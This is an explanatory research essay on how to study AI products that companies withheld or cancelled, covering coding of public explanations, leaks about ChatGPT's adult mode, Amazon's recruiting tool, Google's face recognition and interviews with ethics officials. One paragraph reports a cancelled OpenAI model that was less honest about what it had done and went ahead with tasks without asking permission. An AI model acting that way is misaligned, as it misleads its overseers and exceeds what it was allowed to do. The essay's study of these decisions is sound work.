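A researcher who wants to compare many such statements can sort them into six categories.

| Code | When to use it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit hazard | The company cites possible harm or safety concerns | "People could use it for fraud" |
| Quality | The product does not work well enough | "It isn't up to our standards" |
| Timing | The company wants more time but does not say why | "We need a few more weeks" |
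| Priorities | Staff or money are going elsewhere | "We are focusing on our core product" |
| Legal uncertainty | The company is unsure what the law allows | "We are waiting for regulators to clarify the rules" |
| No explanation | The company says nothing, or confirms the change without a reason | "We don't comment on future products" |

The researcher should code only what the company said at the time, since explanations can change once the outcome is known. A statement can have more than one code. Recording who objected as a separate item also helps, because a company can describe a hazard without disclosing that anyone inside had raised it.

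| Case | Public explanation | Code | Disagreement disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Malicious uses such as fake news and spam | Explicit hazard | General doubt, but no individual views |
| Voice Engine, missed date in March 2024 | None | No explanation | None |
| Voice Engine, limited preview in March 2024 | Misuse of imitated voices | Explicit hazard | Feedback from outsiders |
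| Open-weight model, July 2025 | More safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas" | Explicit hazard | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use in cyberattacks | Explicit hazard | None in the account of the decision |

The open-weight case is the hardest to code. Altman mentioned safety but no particular danger. OpenAI's Aidan Clark called the model "phenomenal" but said the standards for an open release were high, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). One coder might list "quality" as another reason because of that remark, while another might read it as a second reference to safety. Two people should therefore code each statement independently and report how often they disagree.

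All four announcements receive the same code, but they are weak evidence of how companies usually explain withholding a system. People know these cases as examples of restraint because the companies cited a hazard, so a list of such examples would leave out the cancelled voice feature. A better study would start with every product a company had postponed or quietly dropped, then code whatever explanation the company gave.

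When a company names a specific hazard, that is its stated reason and may not be the deciding one. Anthropic's word "largely" leaves room for other reasons. Wallace and colleagues similarly wrote that the test results "contributed to" the decision to release gpt-oss. To measure how often the two reasons differ, a researcher needs a second, more candid record of the same decision. Such records exist for some rejected drugs.

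### Totals of internal reviews

Companies can also publish totals for many decisions. Microsoft, for example, issues annual Responsible AI Transparency Reports that describe its internal review of sensitive uses of AI. A count of reviews shows how busy the reviewers were, but not how often they changed a release, unless the company also publishes the outcomes.

Even a count of refusals could mislead. Suppose a company reviews 400 proposals in a year and refuses four. Teams might have withdrawn another 30 after a reviewer warned them informally, and 100 more might have gone ahead only after the team removed a risky feature. Many of those 130 could be averted deployments, but the 1% refusal rate would leave them out and make the review look like a formality. A useful report would count refusals, withdrawals, delays and conditional approvals separately, give the grounds for each, and distinguish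 new systems from ones already in use.

For the gpt-oss review, OpenAI asked outside experts to suggest improvements to its safety tests. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR's own breakdown adds up to eight, probably because it considered one only partly addressed. Both figures describe how OpenAI responded to advice about testing. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model, so neither figure measures objections to the release.

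### Warning or advertisement

Critics suspect that companies announce restraint to advertise the power of their products. Another commenter in the forum thread about OpenAI's 2025 delay called talk of "safety tests" for language models a marketing scheme. The announcements contain plenty of promotion. Anthropic's announcement included benchmark scores and future prices alongside its warnings about cyberattacks, and OpenAI ended its explanation of the GPT-2 decision by inviting job applications.

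Defenders reply that an announcement gives other people time to prepare. The programmer Simon Willison took this view of Anthropic's decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Anthropic said that by June its partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws. It acknowledged that checking and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck, so finding them early helps only if repairs keep up.

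The argument that withholding a system gives society time to prepare is weaker when the danger is already familiar. A commentator for GZERO Media argued that nobody needed a limited trial of Voice Engine to understand the risks, because criminals were already imitating children's voices to extort money from parents. OpenAI could answer that its preview was also meant to prompt action, such as getting banks to stop using voices to verify customers.

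An announcement that a company is withholding a system can be both a warning and marketing. For example, "This model is unusually good at breaking into computers" is a warning to a bank and an advertisement to a security firm. Readers can't tell from the wording which motive the company had, so it is more useful to ask whether the company made claims that outsiders could later check.

For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a description of the flaw. The code does not reveal the description, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company already had it in April. This check can expose an exaggerated claim about the model's abilities, but it cannot show why Anthropic withheld the model. The company also promised to report on the project within 90 days and published early results by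 2 June, well before the deadline. OpenAI likewise published the six-month report it had promised on GPT-2.

A promise to publish a report is easier to keep than a promise to withhold a model until it meets some condition. OpenAI came closest to making the second kind of promise with Voice Engine. It said that any broad release should include a way to verify that speakers had agreed to the use of their voices, and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would refuse to copy. OpenAI later required a consent recording, which matches the first safeguard, but its public instructions for developers do not mention a list of prominent people.

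For gpt-oss, METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for deciding that a model had reached "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks but did not disclose them, so outsiders cannot tell how close the model came to them.

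## What leaks reveal and which cases they miss

OpenAI's planned adult mode for ChatGPT, which would have allowed erotic conversations, missed two launch dates before the company put it on hold in March 2026. OpenAI explained each decision in a sentence or two. Most of what outsiders know about the internal opposition comes from people who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times*, nearly all anonymously. Few unreleased products have left so much evidence, but outsiders still can't be sure why OpenAI stopped.

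### Adult mode, from announcement to shelving

- May 2024: OpenAI said it was exploring whether its models could responsibly produce material such as erotica "in age-appropriate contexts", according to Michigan Public (2024).
- 14 October 2025: Sam Altman announced on X that verified adults would get erotica in December. eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again* gives the date of the post. Altman had not warned his staff, and OpenAI had introduced a council of advisers on well-being only hours earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.
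- 11 December 2025: Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters to expect the feature in the first quarter of 2026. The company wanted to get better at predicting users' ages first, as Peters (2025), in *ChatGPT’s ‘adult mode’ is expected to debut in Q1 2026*, reported.
- January 2026: OpenAI briefed the council on its plans, and the members unanimously objected. On 20 January the company began rolling out age prediction, which it described in OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026).
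- Early March 2026: OpenAI delayed the feature again, without a new date. A spokesperson said the company wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users right now", according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*.
- Later in March 2026: The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the council's opposition. OpenAI still intended to launch.
- 26 March 2026: The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely, and the company confirmed that it was on hold.

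OpenAI had not revived the adult mode by 6 September 2026, when *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026) reported that the mode had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content. In August, the company had started moving every user it could identify as under 18 to a separate teenage version, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI was therefore still relying on age detection, which the adult mode would also have needed.

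### Who objected, and to what

The leaks and company statements attribute different reasons to five groups.

| Group | Reported reason | Internal objection? |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers | Users could become emotionally dependent, and minors would get past the age check | Yes |
| Staff | Compulsive use, increasingly extreme content, less contact with real people, conflict with OpenAI's mission | Yes |
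| Engineers | The model was hard to train and produced illegal scenarios | Only if someone warned of harm |
| Investors | Too much risk to OpenAI's reputation for too little revenue | No |
| The company | It needed long-term research and wanted to concentrate on core products | No, these are stated reasons |

The advisers' objection is the clearest. OpenAI had chosen the council's eight members, so they count as appointed advisers even though they were not employees. One of them cited people who had died by suicide after becoming attached to ChatGPT and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

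Several staff members objected to adult mode. A former senior employee told the *Financial Times* that the feature had contributed to their decision to leave, according to Business Today (2026). This counts as an internal objection if they raised it before leaving. OpenAI dismissed another opponent, the safety executive Ryan Beiermeister, in January, saying that she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to Landymore, who summarised the *Wall Street Journal*'s report for Futurism. Her opposition to adult mode counts as an internal objection whichever side is right about the dismissal.

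The engineers' problems are harder to classify. When they trained models on data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Engineers could have reported this as a technical problem that would delay the release, or objected to the release because the models would describe crimes. The accounts of the leak don't distinguish between the two.

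Investors count as internal objectors only if they sit on the board, and their reported concern was mainly commercial. The outsiders who attacked the plan as soon as Altman announced it don't count either. They included the billionaire Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (Fortune, 2025).

Adult mode therefore meets every condition for an averted deployment except perhaps the third, that OpenAI stopped because of the internal objections.

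### Why the deciding reason is still unknown

News organisations summarised the same *Financial Times* report but gave different causes for OpenAI's decision. heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* said that investors' criticism and internal resistance were reportedly decisive. The Next Web suggested that the investors' objection may have decided it. Sriram, writing for Reuters, began with OpenAI's wish to focus on its core products. The OECD's incident monitor lists the case as a hazard. Its AI-generated summary, *OpenAI Halts Launch of Explicit Content Chatbot Amid Risk Concerns* (2026), states that OpenAI made the decision "to avoid possible harm". A researcher who relied on that entry alone would record an averted deployment and see no reason to doubt the stated cause.

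The council objected in January, but OpenAI kept planning a launch for about two more months, so the council's warning was not enough on its own. By late March the company was closing other projects, including its Sora video app, and preparing for a possible stock market listing, which makes a commercial explanation plausible. An observer quoted in Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) expected that OpenAI and its competitors for large business customers "won't be able to go down this route", whatever their staff thought.

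But a warning can be a deciding reason even if it would not have stopped the launch by itself. Suppose concern about minors had delayed the launch from December to March, and a review of unprofitable projects had then cancelled the feature. Without the concern, the feature would already have been public when the review began, so both reasons would count as deciding under the definition.

The reasons also affect each other. According to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*, investors feared for OpenAI's reputation partly because xAI's chatbot Grok had produced fake nude images of real people, including children. A harmful product is bad for business, so treating harm and business as competing explanations is artificial. The leak may also have influenced the decision. The *Wall Street Journal* published the advisers' warning shortly before OpenAI shelved the feature,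 which made any later injury to a user much more embarrassing for the company.

The evidence about the delay in early March may be better. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said that internal concerns, technical challenges and other priorities had contributed to it, which would be an unusual admission. Fast Company, however, attributed the explanation about technical challenges to sources at OpenAI who had spoken to the *Wall Street Journal*. A researcher would need to check the *Journal*'s article before treating the explanation as a company statement. If OpenAI did say this, the delay is a stronger candidate for an averted deployment than the shelving.

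OpenAI was much more open about a language model it cancelled in September 2026. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped it over concerns its researchers raised during testing. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said on the record that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The model was also more capable than earlier ones, so OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to release it. Jain spoke for the company and had an interest in presenting it well. Even so, this case meets all four conditions more clearly than adult mode does, because a responsible official gave the researchers' concerns as the reason.

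### Ten per cent or twelve

Reports disagree about how often OpenAI's age check failed. The figures come from two newspapers, and journalists changed them as they passed them on.

According to Engadget's summary, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the system had "at one point" classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*, left out "at one point", which made an earlier measurement sound current. Fast Company reported the figure as "almost one in 10", although 12% is more than one in ten.

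The *Financial Times* reported an error rate of more than 10%, according to Business Today, Engadget and heise. The Next Web rounded this to "approximately 10 per cent" and said that one in ten users could be misclassified. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* then included the *Wall Street Journal*'s figure of 12% in its summary of the *Financial Times* story.

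The two original figures are compatible, since 12% is more than 10%, but they may not measure the same thing. If a system checks 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, and classes 12 minors as adults and 90 adults as minors, it misses 12% of the minors but makes 102 mistakes, an overall error rate of 10.2%. The 12 minors could reach erotic chats, while the 90 adults would only have to prove their age. The *Wall Street Journal*'s figure is therefore more useful for judging the danger to children. With about 100 million underage users a week, a 12% miss rate would expose up to 12 million of them.

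OpenAI did not dispute either figure in these accounts. It said that its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon had never announced its AI recruiting software, unlike adult mode, which was public from the start. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters described the software in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), based on anonymous accounts from five people familiar with the project. The team started work in 2014 on programs that gave job applicants one to five stars, and trained the programs on ten years of applications, mostly from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the software was not treating men and women equally for technical jobs. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

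Amazon changed the programs to treat such terms neutrally but could not rule out that they would discriminate in other ways. It disbanded the team by early 2017, more than a year and a half before the public heard of the project.

Amazon replied that its recruiters had never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said that recruiters had looked at its recommendations but had not relied on them alone. Both accounts could be true, depending on what Amazon meant by "evaluate". The company did not deny that recruiters had seen the rankings.

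The sources also said that the software recommended unqualified people and produced results almost at random. The company would probably have cancelled a recruiting tool that bad even if it had been equally bad for men and women, though people often cite this as a case of a company cancelling a biased system. Dastin did not report that any particular person had objected to its use either, so the case doesn't clearly meet the second or third condition.

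### A safeguard that OpenAI kept back

In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had a tool for identifying text written by ChatGPT and had been debating for about two years whether to release it. The tool slightly changes how ChatGPT chooses words, leaving a statistical pattern, or watermark, that readers don't notice but a detector can find. According to internal documents, it was 99.9% accurate when there was enough text. Teachers could have used it to catch students who had ChatGPT write their essays.

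Some of the reported objections were commercial. In an OpenAI survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had watermarks and a rival did not. OpenAI's spokeswoman mentioned the risk that the watermarking tool could disproportionately affect non-native English speakers. Supporters inside the company thought the tool's benefits outweighed these concerns.

Withholding the detector was an averted deployment if concern for non-native speakers decided the matter, and a product decision if the survey did. In either case, teachers went without a tool that might have helped them, and the staff who worried most about cheating argued for release. A count of averted deployments would include some decisions that left the public less safe.

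### Weighing anonymous sources

Additional sources strengthen a report only if they know things independently. Dastin's five people are better evidence than one, but they would not be if they had all heard the same rumour from the same manager. The many articles about adult mode's shelving add little to the evidence because they rest largely on one *Financial Times* report. According to Engadget, that report relied on two people for its account of the training problems. It also cited two people on investors' doubts, according to The Next Web, and they may have been the same two.

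Sources can establish only what they had access to. An engineer can describe what the model produced in testing, and an investor knows what investors complained about, but neither necessarily knows why the chief executive made the decision. No source in the published summaries of the adult mode story is described as having been in the meeting where OpenAI decided to shelve it. The leaks are therefore good evidence that people objected, but weaker evidence that their objections led OpenAI to shelve adult mode.

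A source's motives can distort emphasis even when every fact is correct. Someone who resigned over a feature may want to believe their protest helped stop it. An investor may prefer to be remembered as prudent, and a company preparing to sell shares would rather describe a retreat as careful research. Statements that embarrass the speaker deserve more weight. Dastin's sources were describing the failure of a project they knew well, so they were less likely to be flattering themselves.

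Leaked documents are valuable because people wrote them before the argument became public. The watermarking story drew on internal documents as well as interviews, so the survey result doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But a leaker chooses which documents to hand over, and a survey showing that users might leave doesn't prove that executives acted on it.

The company's reply is also evidence, and a specific denial can narrow the dispute, as Amazon's did. The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that when the AFP news agency asked OpenAI about adult mode, a spokesperson had "nothing further to add" to what the company had told the *Financial Times*. This reply neither confirms nor refutes the account of staff objections.

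### Which cases leak

Adult mode had almost everything that makes a leak likely. Altman had announced it with a launch date. Employees, advisers and investors knew of the plans. The dispute lasted for months, and the council learned that OpenAI meant to go ahead despite its advice. Some opponents left the company. The dispute was also about sexual content, and OpenAI is so famous that a quarrel over one of its features is international news.

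Former employees can keep public attention on a subject without leaking anything. Two weeks after Altman's announcement, Steven Adler, a former head of product safety at OpenAI, publicly questioned whether the company could manage the risks. His essay, published in India by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, called for regular public reports on mental health risks. Adler had already left, so his criticism was not an internal objection, but it gave reporters another reason to look into the plan.

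Not every leaked case has all of these features. Amazon had announced nothing, but it was famous and had disbanded a team whose members could later talk to a reporter. OpenAI's watermarking project was the subject of a long dispute, and its supporters were frustrated that the tool had not been released.

The chance that a cancelled release leaks depends on how many people know about it and whether they have a grievance. If *n* people know and each has an independent probability *p* of telling a reporter, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Suppose *p* is 2% for people with a grievance. The chance of a leak is then about 10% with five such people and about 87% with a hundred. If the company settles the dispute to everyone's satisfaction and *p* falls to 0.1%, the chance with a hundred people drops to about 10%. These probabilities are invented, and real colleagues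 influence one another, but a large, satisfied department could plausibly be no more likely to leak than a small team with a grievance. Whistleblower protection might raise *p*, though mainly for people who still think something is wrong.

The cancelled voice feature would be very unlikely to leak. The psychologist got her way, so she has no reason to break her confidentiality agreement. A journalist who heard about the meeting might not think it was worth reporting, since everybody behaved sensibly. Many small companies and public agencies also cancel software that few national reporters would cover, even if someone offered them the documents.

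Leaks are therefore most likely to miss objections that succeeded early and amicably. The deciding reason may also be easiest to identify in these cases, because the objection succeeded before investors, bad publicity or a change of strategy gave the company another reason to stop.

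## What interviews and books disclose years later

People who settle a dispute amicably rarely leak it, but they may describe it later if they are proud of the result. Interviews, talks and a few books have revealed several AI products that companies held back between 2010 and 2022. The people involved often explain far more than their company did at the time, but they have also had time to embellish their accounts.

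### The highway feature Google dropped

In about 2012, Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, had software that could drive on a freeway while a person sat ready to take over. According to Dave (2017), in *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*, the team saw this as a quick way to get a product on the market, so release was a realistic prospect.

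Google dropped the freeway software and soon gave a reason. In May 2014, when the company unveiled a small car with no steering wheel, its co-founder Sergey Brin said that it had changed course more than a year earlier, after employees tried the software on their commutes. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes those tests. The volunteers had signed forms promising to pay attention all the time, and they knew they were on camera. One still turned round at 65 miles an hour to search the back seat for his laptop so that he could charge his phone.

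The most famous detail did not emerge until October 2017, when Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, showed reporters videos of test users putting on make-up, fiddling with their phones and, in one case, napping. He said that a couple of days after the nap, the company decided to concentrate on fully driverless cars. Matousek reported in *Google's self-driving car project stopped working on a system* that Krafcik told the story again at the Frankfurt motor show in 2019, this time adding that the better such a system works, the more people trust it.

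The accounts are not fully consistent. Waymo's 2015 post dates the tests to autumn 2012, but Krafcik's videos are from 2013. According to the post, the team also spent some time on ways to keep drivers alert, so the decision seems slower than one made within days of a nap. Krafcik joined in 2015, so he was repeating what colleagues had told him. The videos are much better evidence than his memory, but they show only what the drivers did.

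Former members of the project have described a different argument. Business Insider's *Here's the biggest thing Google got wrong about self-driving cars*, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, says that some of the team wanted partial automation but Google's other co-founder, Larry Page, refused. He kept pushing for full autonomy although staff told him it was holding back progress. Both versions mention that drivers' attention wandered. They differ on whether Google would have sold the feature if drivers had stayed alert, and therefore on whether safety was a deciding reason. Waymo's own post gives a second motive, to help people who cannot drive.

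The case is therefore a weaker example of a deployment stopped by internal objections than it first appears. Engineers saw the danger and Google stopped, but none of these accounts names anyone who argued against a launch. The staff known to have disagreed with the decision to stop wanted to continue.

### Face identification, withheld and then revived

In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said of software that could recognise a person from a phone photograph, "We built that technology, and we withheld it." CNN's *Google taking more cautious stance on privacy* (2011) reports that the software was meant for an app called Google Goggles, and that in March that year Google still planned to release it eventually.

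Schmidt's sentence makes the decision sound simpler than it was. According to ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms*, he had told the *Financial Times* a year earlier that Google was holding back face recognition because of criticism of its privacy record. Google had delayed the feature but kept it in its plans before dropping it. The reasons were also mixed. Schmidt raised a concern about harm, warning that "an evil dictator could use that against you", while CNN reported that Google feared a backlash. Schmidt did not mention any employee who had objected.

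Accounts of the product differ. CNN described an app that would recognise people who had added their own photographs to a database. The Star Tribune reported that Schmidt later told an audience at the University of Minnesota about a system that could identify everyone in a room. He said it had a 50% chance of recognising someone facing the camera if at least 13 pictures of them were on the internet. These may have been two systems, or one that sounded more alarming when Schmidt described it again.

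Unnamed sources revealed Facebook's work on a facial recognition app. Business Insider's *Facebook built a facial recognition app that let employees identify people* reported in 2019 that staff had built and tested the app in 2015 and 2016. When pointed at a face, it took three to five seconds to show a name and profile picture. One source said that an early version could identify anyone Facebook had enough data on. The company denied this and said the app recognised only employees and their friends who had switched on face recognition. It also called the app one of many internal experiments. If so, it may never have been close to release.

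The *New York Times* returned to the subject in 2023 in an article by Kashmir Hill, who had just written *Your Face Belongs to Us*, a book about face recognition. Schneier (2023), in *On Technologies for Automatic Facial Recognition*, quotes her description of a Facebook engineer who had worn a device on his head that named people by their faces. Six years later, the engineer had moved to Apple, and the company, by then called Meta, had not released a version of the device. IAPP's *Facebook, Google have unreleased biometrics capabilities* adds that Meta's Andrew Bosworth told staff in 2021 that naming a stranger at a dinner party would be "hugely controversial".

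Unlike an interview with one executive, a book can compare several companies. Hill found that the large technology firms had stopped such projects because they were afraid to deploy them, according to a review by SiliconANGLE (2023). They may have feared hurting people or being blamed, and only the first motive makes a case an averted deployment. Hill also wrote that Facebook could "bide its time until some other company broke through", which sounds more like commercial patience than restraint.

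Meta's later plans make it more plausible that the company was waiting. In 2021 it considered face recognition for an early version of its smart glasses and declined for technical and ethical reasons, according to SAN's *Why Meta is waiting for the right moment to introduce smart glasses*. By 2025 it was planning a feature called Name Tag that would identify people for the wearer. Meta staff wrote in an internal memo that May that political tumult in the United States made it a good time to launch, according to a 2026 *New York Times* article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Meta Plans to Add Facial Recognition to Its Smart Glasses*. In June 2026 *Wired* found the software already inside an app linked to the glasses, though the feature was not yet available, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta secretly added facial recognition to its smart glasses*.

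The ethical concerns of 2021 may still have been sincere. The technical problems may have eased since then, and one option for Name Tag would identify only people connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms. But Meta cared about the timing of criticism in 2025, and it may have cared in 2021 too. A history written in 2023 would have recorded that Meta gave up the product, when Meta may only have delayed it.

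### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but did not release it to the public until March 2023. Its explanation for the delay has since changed in emphasis. *Core Views on AI Safety*, published when the release began, said that Anthropic had decided to prioritise safety research over public deployment and did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It added that Claude was now closer to what other companies offered. It did not mention an arms race or the cost of waiting.

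Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later explained why the company had waited. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, reports that Amodei had wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei said, "but it's not totally clear-cut." He sounded surer in February 2026. NDTV reported that he told a podcast that Anthropic had feared an "arms race" and that waiting was "very commercially expensive".

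Tom Brown, another co-founder, gave a more practical reason for the delay in Y Combinator's interview *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025). According to a machine-written summary of the interview, Anthropic was unsure how Claude would affect society and also lacked the infrastructure to serve the model to the public. If the summary is accurate, Anthropic could not have launched Claude widely in the summer of 2022, whatever it thought about a race. Its worries might have extended the delay without causing all of it.

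Amodei says that once ChatGPT had started the race, releasing Claude could no longer start one, so Anthropic went ahead. That is consistent with his explanation, but a company that had seen a rival's product succeed and wanted to catch up would have done the same.

Amodei estimates that the world "probably" gained a few months. If ChatGPT launched about three months after the decision, as Perrigo reports, the delay could have postponed the race by about three months at most. Any time Anthropic needed to build its infrastructure would reduce that gain.

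### What the ethics chiefs told Reuters

In September 2021, AI ethics officials at Google, Microsoft and IBM described decisions their companies had not previously made public. Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* named the officials and the committees involved, so these accounts are much easier to examine than an anonymous leak.

Microsoft's case best fits the definition of an averted deployment. The company built software that could reproduce a voice from a short sample, and an internal panel debated it for more than two years. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the panel weighed the benefit to people with impaired speech against risks such as political deepfakes. The panel delayed the full release until February 2021 and narrowed it to approved buyers. Microsoft also verified that the people whose voices the buyers copied had consented.

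Google's emotion-reading features are nearly as strong an example. The company sold a service that labeled faces in photographs as showing joy, sorrow, anger or surprise. One of its committees blocked the team's plan to add 13 more emotions, including embarrassment and contentment, according to the fuller version of the Reuters article in Claims Journal. Jen Gennai, who led Google's Responsible Innovation team, said a more senior panel had already held back new emotion services, partly because facial expressions mean different things in different cultures.

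The other two decisions are closer to choosing not to develop a system. In October 2020, a Google Cloud committee of about 20 people voted unanimously against helping a financial firm use AI to decide who should get loans, because a system trained on past lending might repeat past discrimination. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, IBM's AI board refused a client's request to adapt face recognition to detect fevers and face coverings. Customers had proposed both projects, and neither company is reported to have had a finished system ready to launch.

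Unlike most of these stories, the lending case has a document from the time. Google's committee told staff in a written policy that research on unfair bias had to catch up first. "Until that time, we are not in a position to deploy solutions," the committee wrote. It wrote this for Google's sales team, not for reporters. Google also had a commercial motive to accept, because it had expected the market to be worth billions of dollars a year.

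### A claim nobody can check

Alex Spinelli, chief technologist of the software company LivePerson, told Fortune in 2021 that he had cancelled AI projects there and at previous employers because of concerns about the technology. The projects used customers' data to predict their behaviour, according to *Why companies are thinking twice about using artificial intelligence* (Vanian, 2021). Spinelli would not name the earlier employers.

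Spinelli had worked at Amazon, the advertising group McCann Worldgroup and Thomson Reuters, but without a product or a year, a researcher has nothing specific to ask those companies about, and a former colleague who read the article might not recognise the project. His account may be exactly true. He also hoped that speaking publicly about ethics would lead customers to trust LivePerson, and he invited people to "call us out if we fail", although they cannot do that for a cancellation they cannot identify.

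A researcher should record his claim as a lead and leave it out of any count of confirmed cases. The same article has a slightly better lead from Rumman Chowdhury, who formerly led Accenture's responsible AI team. She said that cosmetics companies had paused face-analysis projects after a 2018 paper on racial and gender bias. She did not name the companies either, but her account gives an investigator the industry and a rough date.

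### How long the accounts took

The lags in this table run from the decision to the first public account, which in several cases came well before the best-known one.

| Case | Decision | First public account | Lag | Who gave it | Document from the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google highway feature | Probably early 2013 | May 2014; the nap, October 2017 | Just over 1 year; more than 4 years for the nap | Co-founder; later a chief executive who had not been there | Videos of the tests, but none of the decision |
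| Google face recognition | Spring 2011, after an earlier delay | May 2011 | Under 3 months | Executive chairman | None |
| Facebook face-naming app | 2016 or later | November 2019 | Under 4 years | Unnamed sources | None |
| Face recognition in Meta's glasses | 2021 | February 2026 at the latest | Up to 5 years | Press report based on unnamed sources | None for 2021; a 2025 memo on the new plan |
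| First Claude | Mid-2022 | March 2023 | 6 to 9 months | The company; later two co-founders | None |
| Google lending project | October 2020 | September 2021 | 11 months | Member of the committee | Policy sent to staff |
| Google emotion features | 2020 | September 2021 | 9 to 20 months | Head of Responsible Innovation and a committee member | None |
| Microsoft voice software | By February 2021 | September 2021 | About 7 months | Chief responsible AI officer | None |
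| IBM fever detection | Early 2020 | September 2021 | About 18 months | Co-chair of the board | None |
| Spinelli's earlier projects | Unknown | January 2021 | Unknown | The executive who cancelled them | None |

"None" means that these accounts do not quote or show a document, though the companies may well have some. Google's lending policy is the only document here that gives a reason for a decision written at the time.

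Most of the known lags are shorter than two years, but the table can include only decisions that somebody has already described, so it may understate how long disclosure usually takes. If companies stopped ten risky products every year and participants always talked about them exactly two years later, a researcher searching at the end of 2026 would find ten cases for 2024 and none for 2025 or 2026, and might conclude that companies had become less cautious.

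### Who gets to tell the story

Later events can change how people remember a decision. By the time Krafcik spoke in Frankfurt, high-profile crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot had made Google's choice look wise. The engineers who wanted to sell a highway feature in 2013 had a reasonable case, but accounts given after the crashes tend to leave it out. Amodei likewise described his fear of a race after one had begun. Anthropic's 2023 post gives his account some support, because the company was already writing about not wanting to speed up AI progress, but that post also came out after ChatGPT.

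Speakers also gain from these stories. Perrigo notes that many people in AI safety saw Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude as a sign that it put safety ahead of money. Waymo's account of the sleeping driver makes its driverless taxis look more responsible than Tesla's product. Mentioning the cost can add to the appeal, since restraint is more impressive if it was expensive, but nobody can know what Anthropic would have earned from an early launch. Amodei's admission that the decision was not clear-cut is more credible.

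Employers influence who speaks. Krafcik showed his videos on a media tour, and the ethics chiefs talked to Reuters as company officials, presumably with permission. A company can let reporters interview the head of a committee that blocked a product but not the member whose warning it ignored. The Reuters interviews include four refusals or restrictions but no example of a risky product that a committee approved over strong dissent. Unlike witnesses under oath, the officials had no legal duty to answer questions about such a case.

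People who objected and lost have more reason to stay silent than those who succeeded. Vanian describes the reaction to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, said the company had censored some of her work. The dispute was about research, not a product launch, but the head of a nonprofit that advises companies on AI bias said people were shocked that someone so respected could have her job at risk. If managers accept two of ten serious objections, and only the two people who raised those give interviews, the public record will include only successful objections.

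Google's car project shows how much the losing side can add to the record. If former members had not spoken to Bloomberg, there would be no sign that Page had overruled anyone, and the nap would look like a complete explanation.

### Reasons that may never have been written down

Despite these faults, participants can explain how they reached a decision, while the paperwork might show only the result. IBM's files, for example, might show only that the board declined a request. Christina Montgomery, who co-chaired the board, said its members had concluded that manual checks for fevers and masks would be enough, and would intrude less on privacy because nobody would keep the photographs. Her account suggests that the refusal depended on having an easy alternative, so the board might have accepted a similar system for a task that people could not do by hand.

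In the Google interviews, Tracy Pizzo Frey, a member of the lending committee, said that she and her counterpart in sales had both been eager for a general rule. The committee had already rejected three similar proposals in a year. Her counterpart apparently preferred a clear no to more weeks-long reviews, though a researcher might have expected sales staff to resist any restriction. People are more likely to mention such a motive in conversation than to put it in a policy.

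## What lawsuits and investigations bring out

A witness in a lawsuit has less choice about which decisions to describe than someone giving an interview, because the other side's lawyers pick many of the questions and lying under oath is a crime. Lawyers can also obtain emails and review records that a company would never publish. But somebody has to sue first, and people usually sue over something a company did rather than a deployment it stopped.

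### How discovery works

In a US civil case, most internal evidence comes out through discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand relevant information from the other. Lawyers send written requests for documents and question witnesses under oath in depositions. They can use subpoenas to demand the same from people and companies outside the case. A company can withhold privileged exchanges with its lawyers, but it normally has to disclose that it is doing so.

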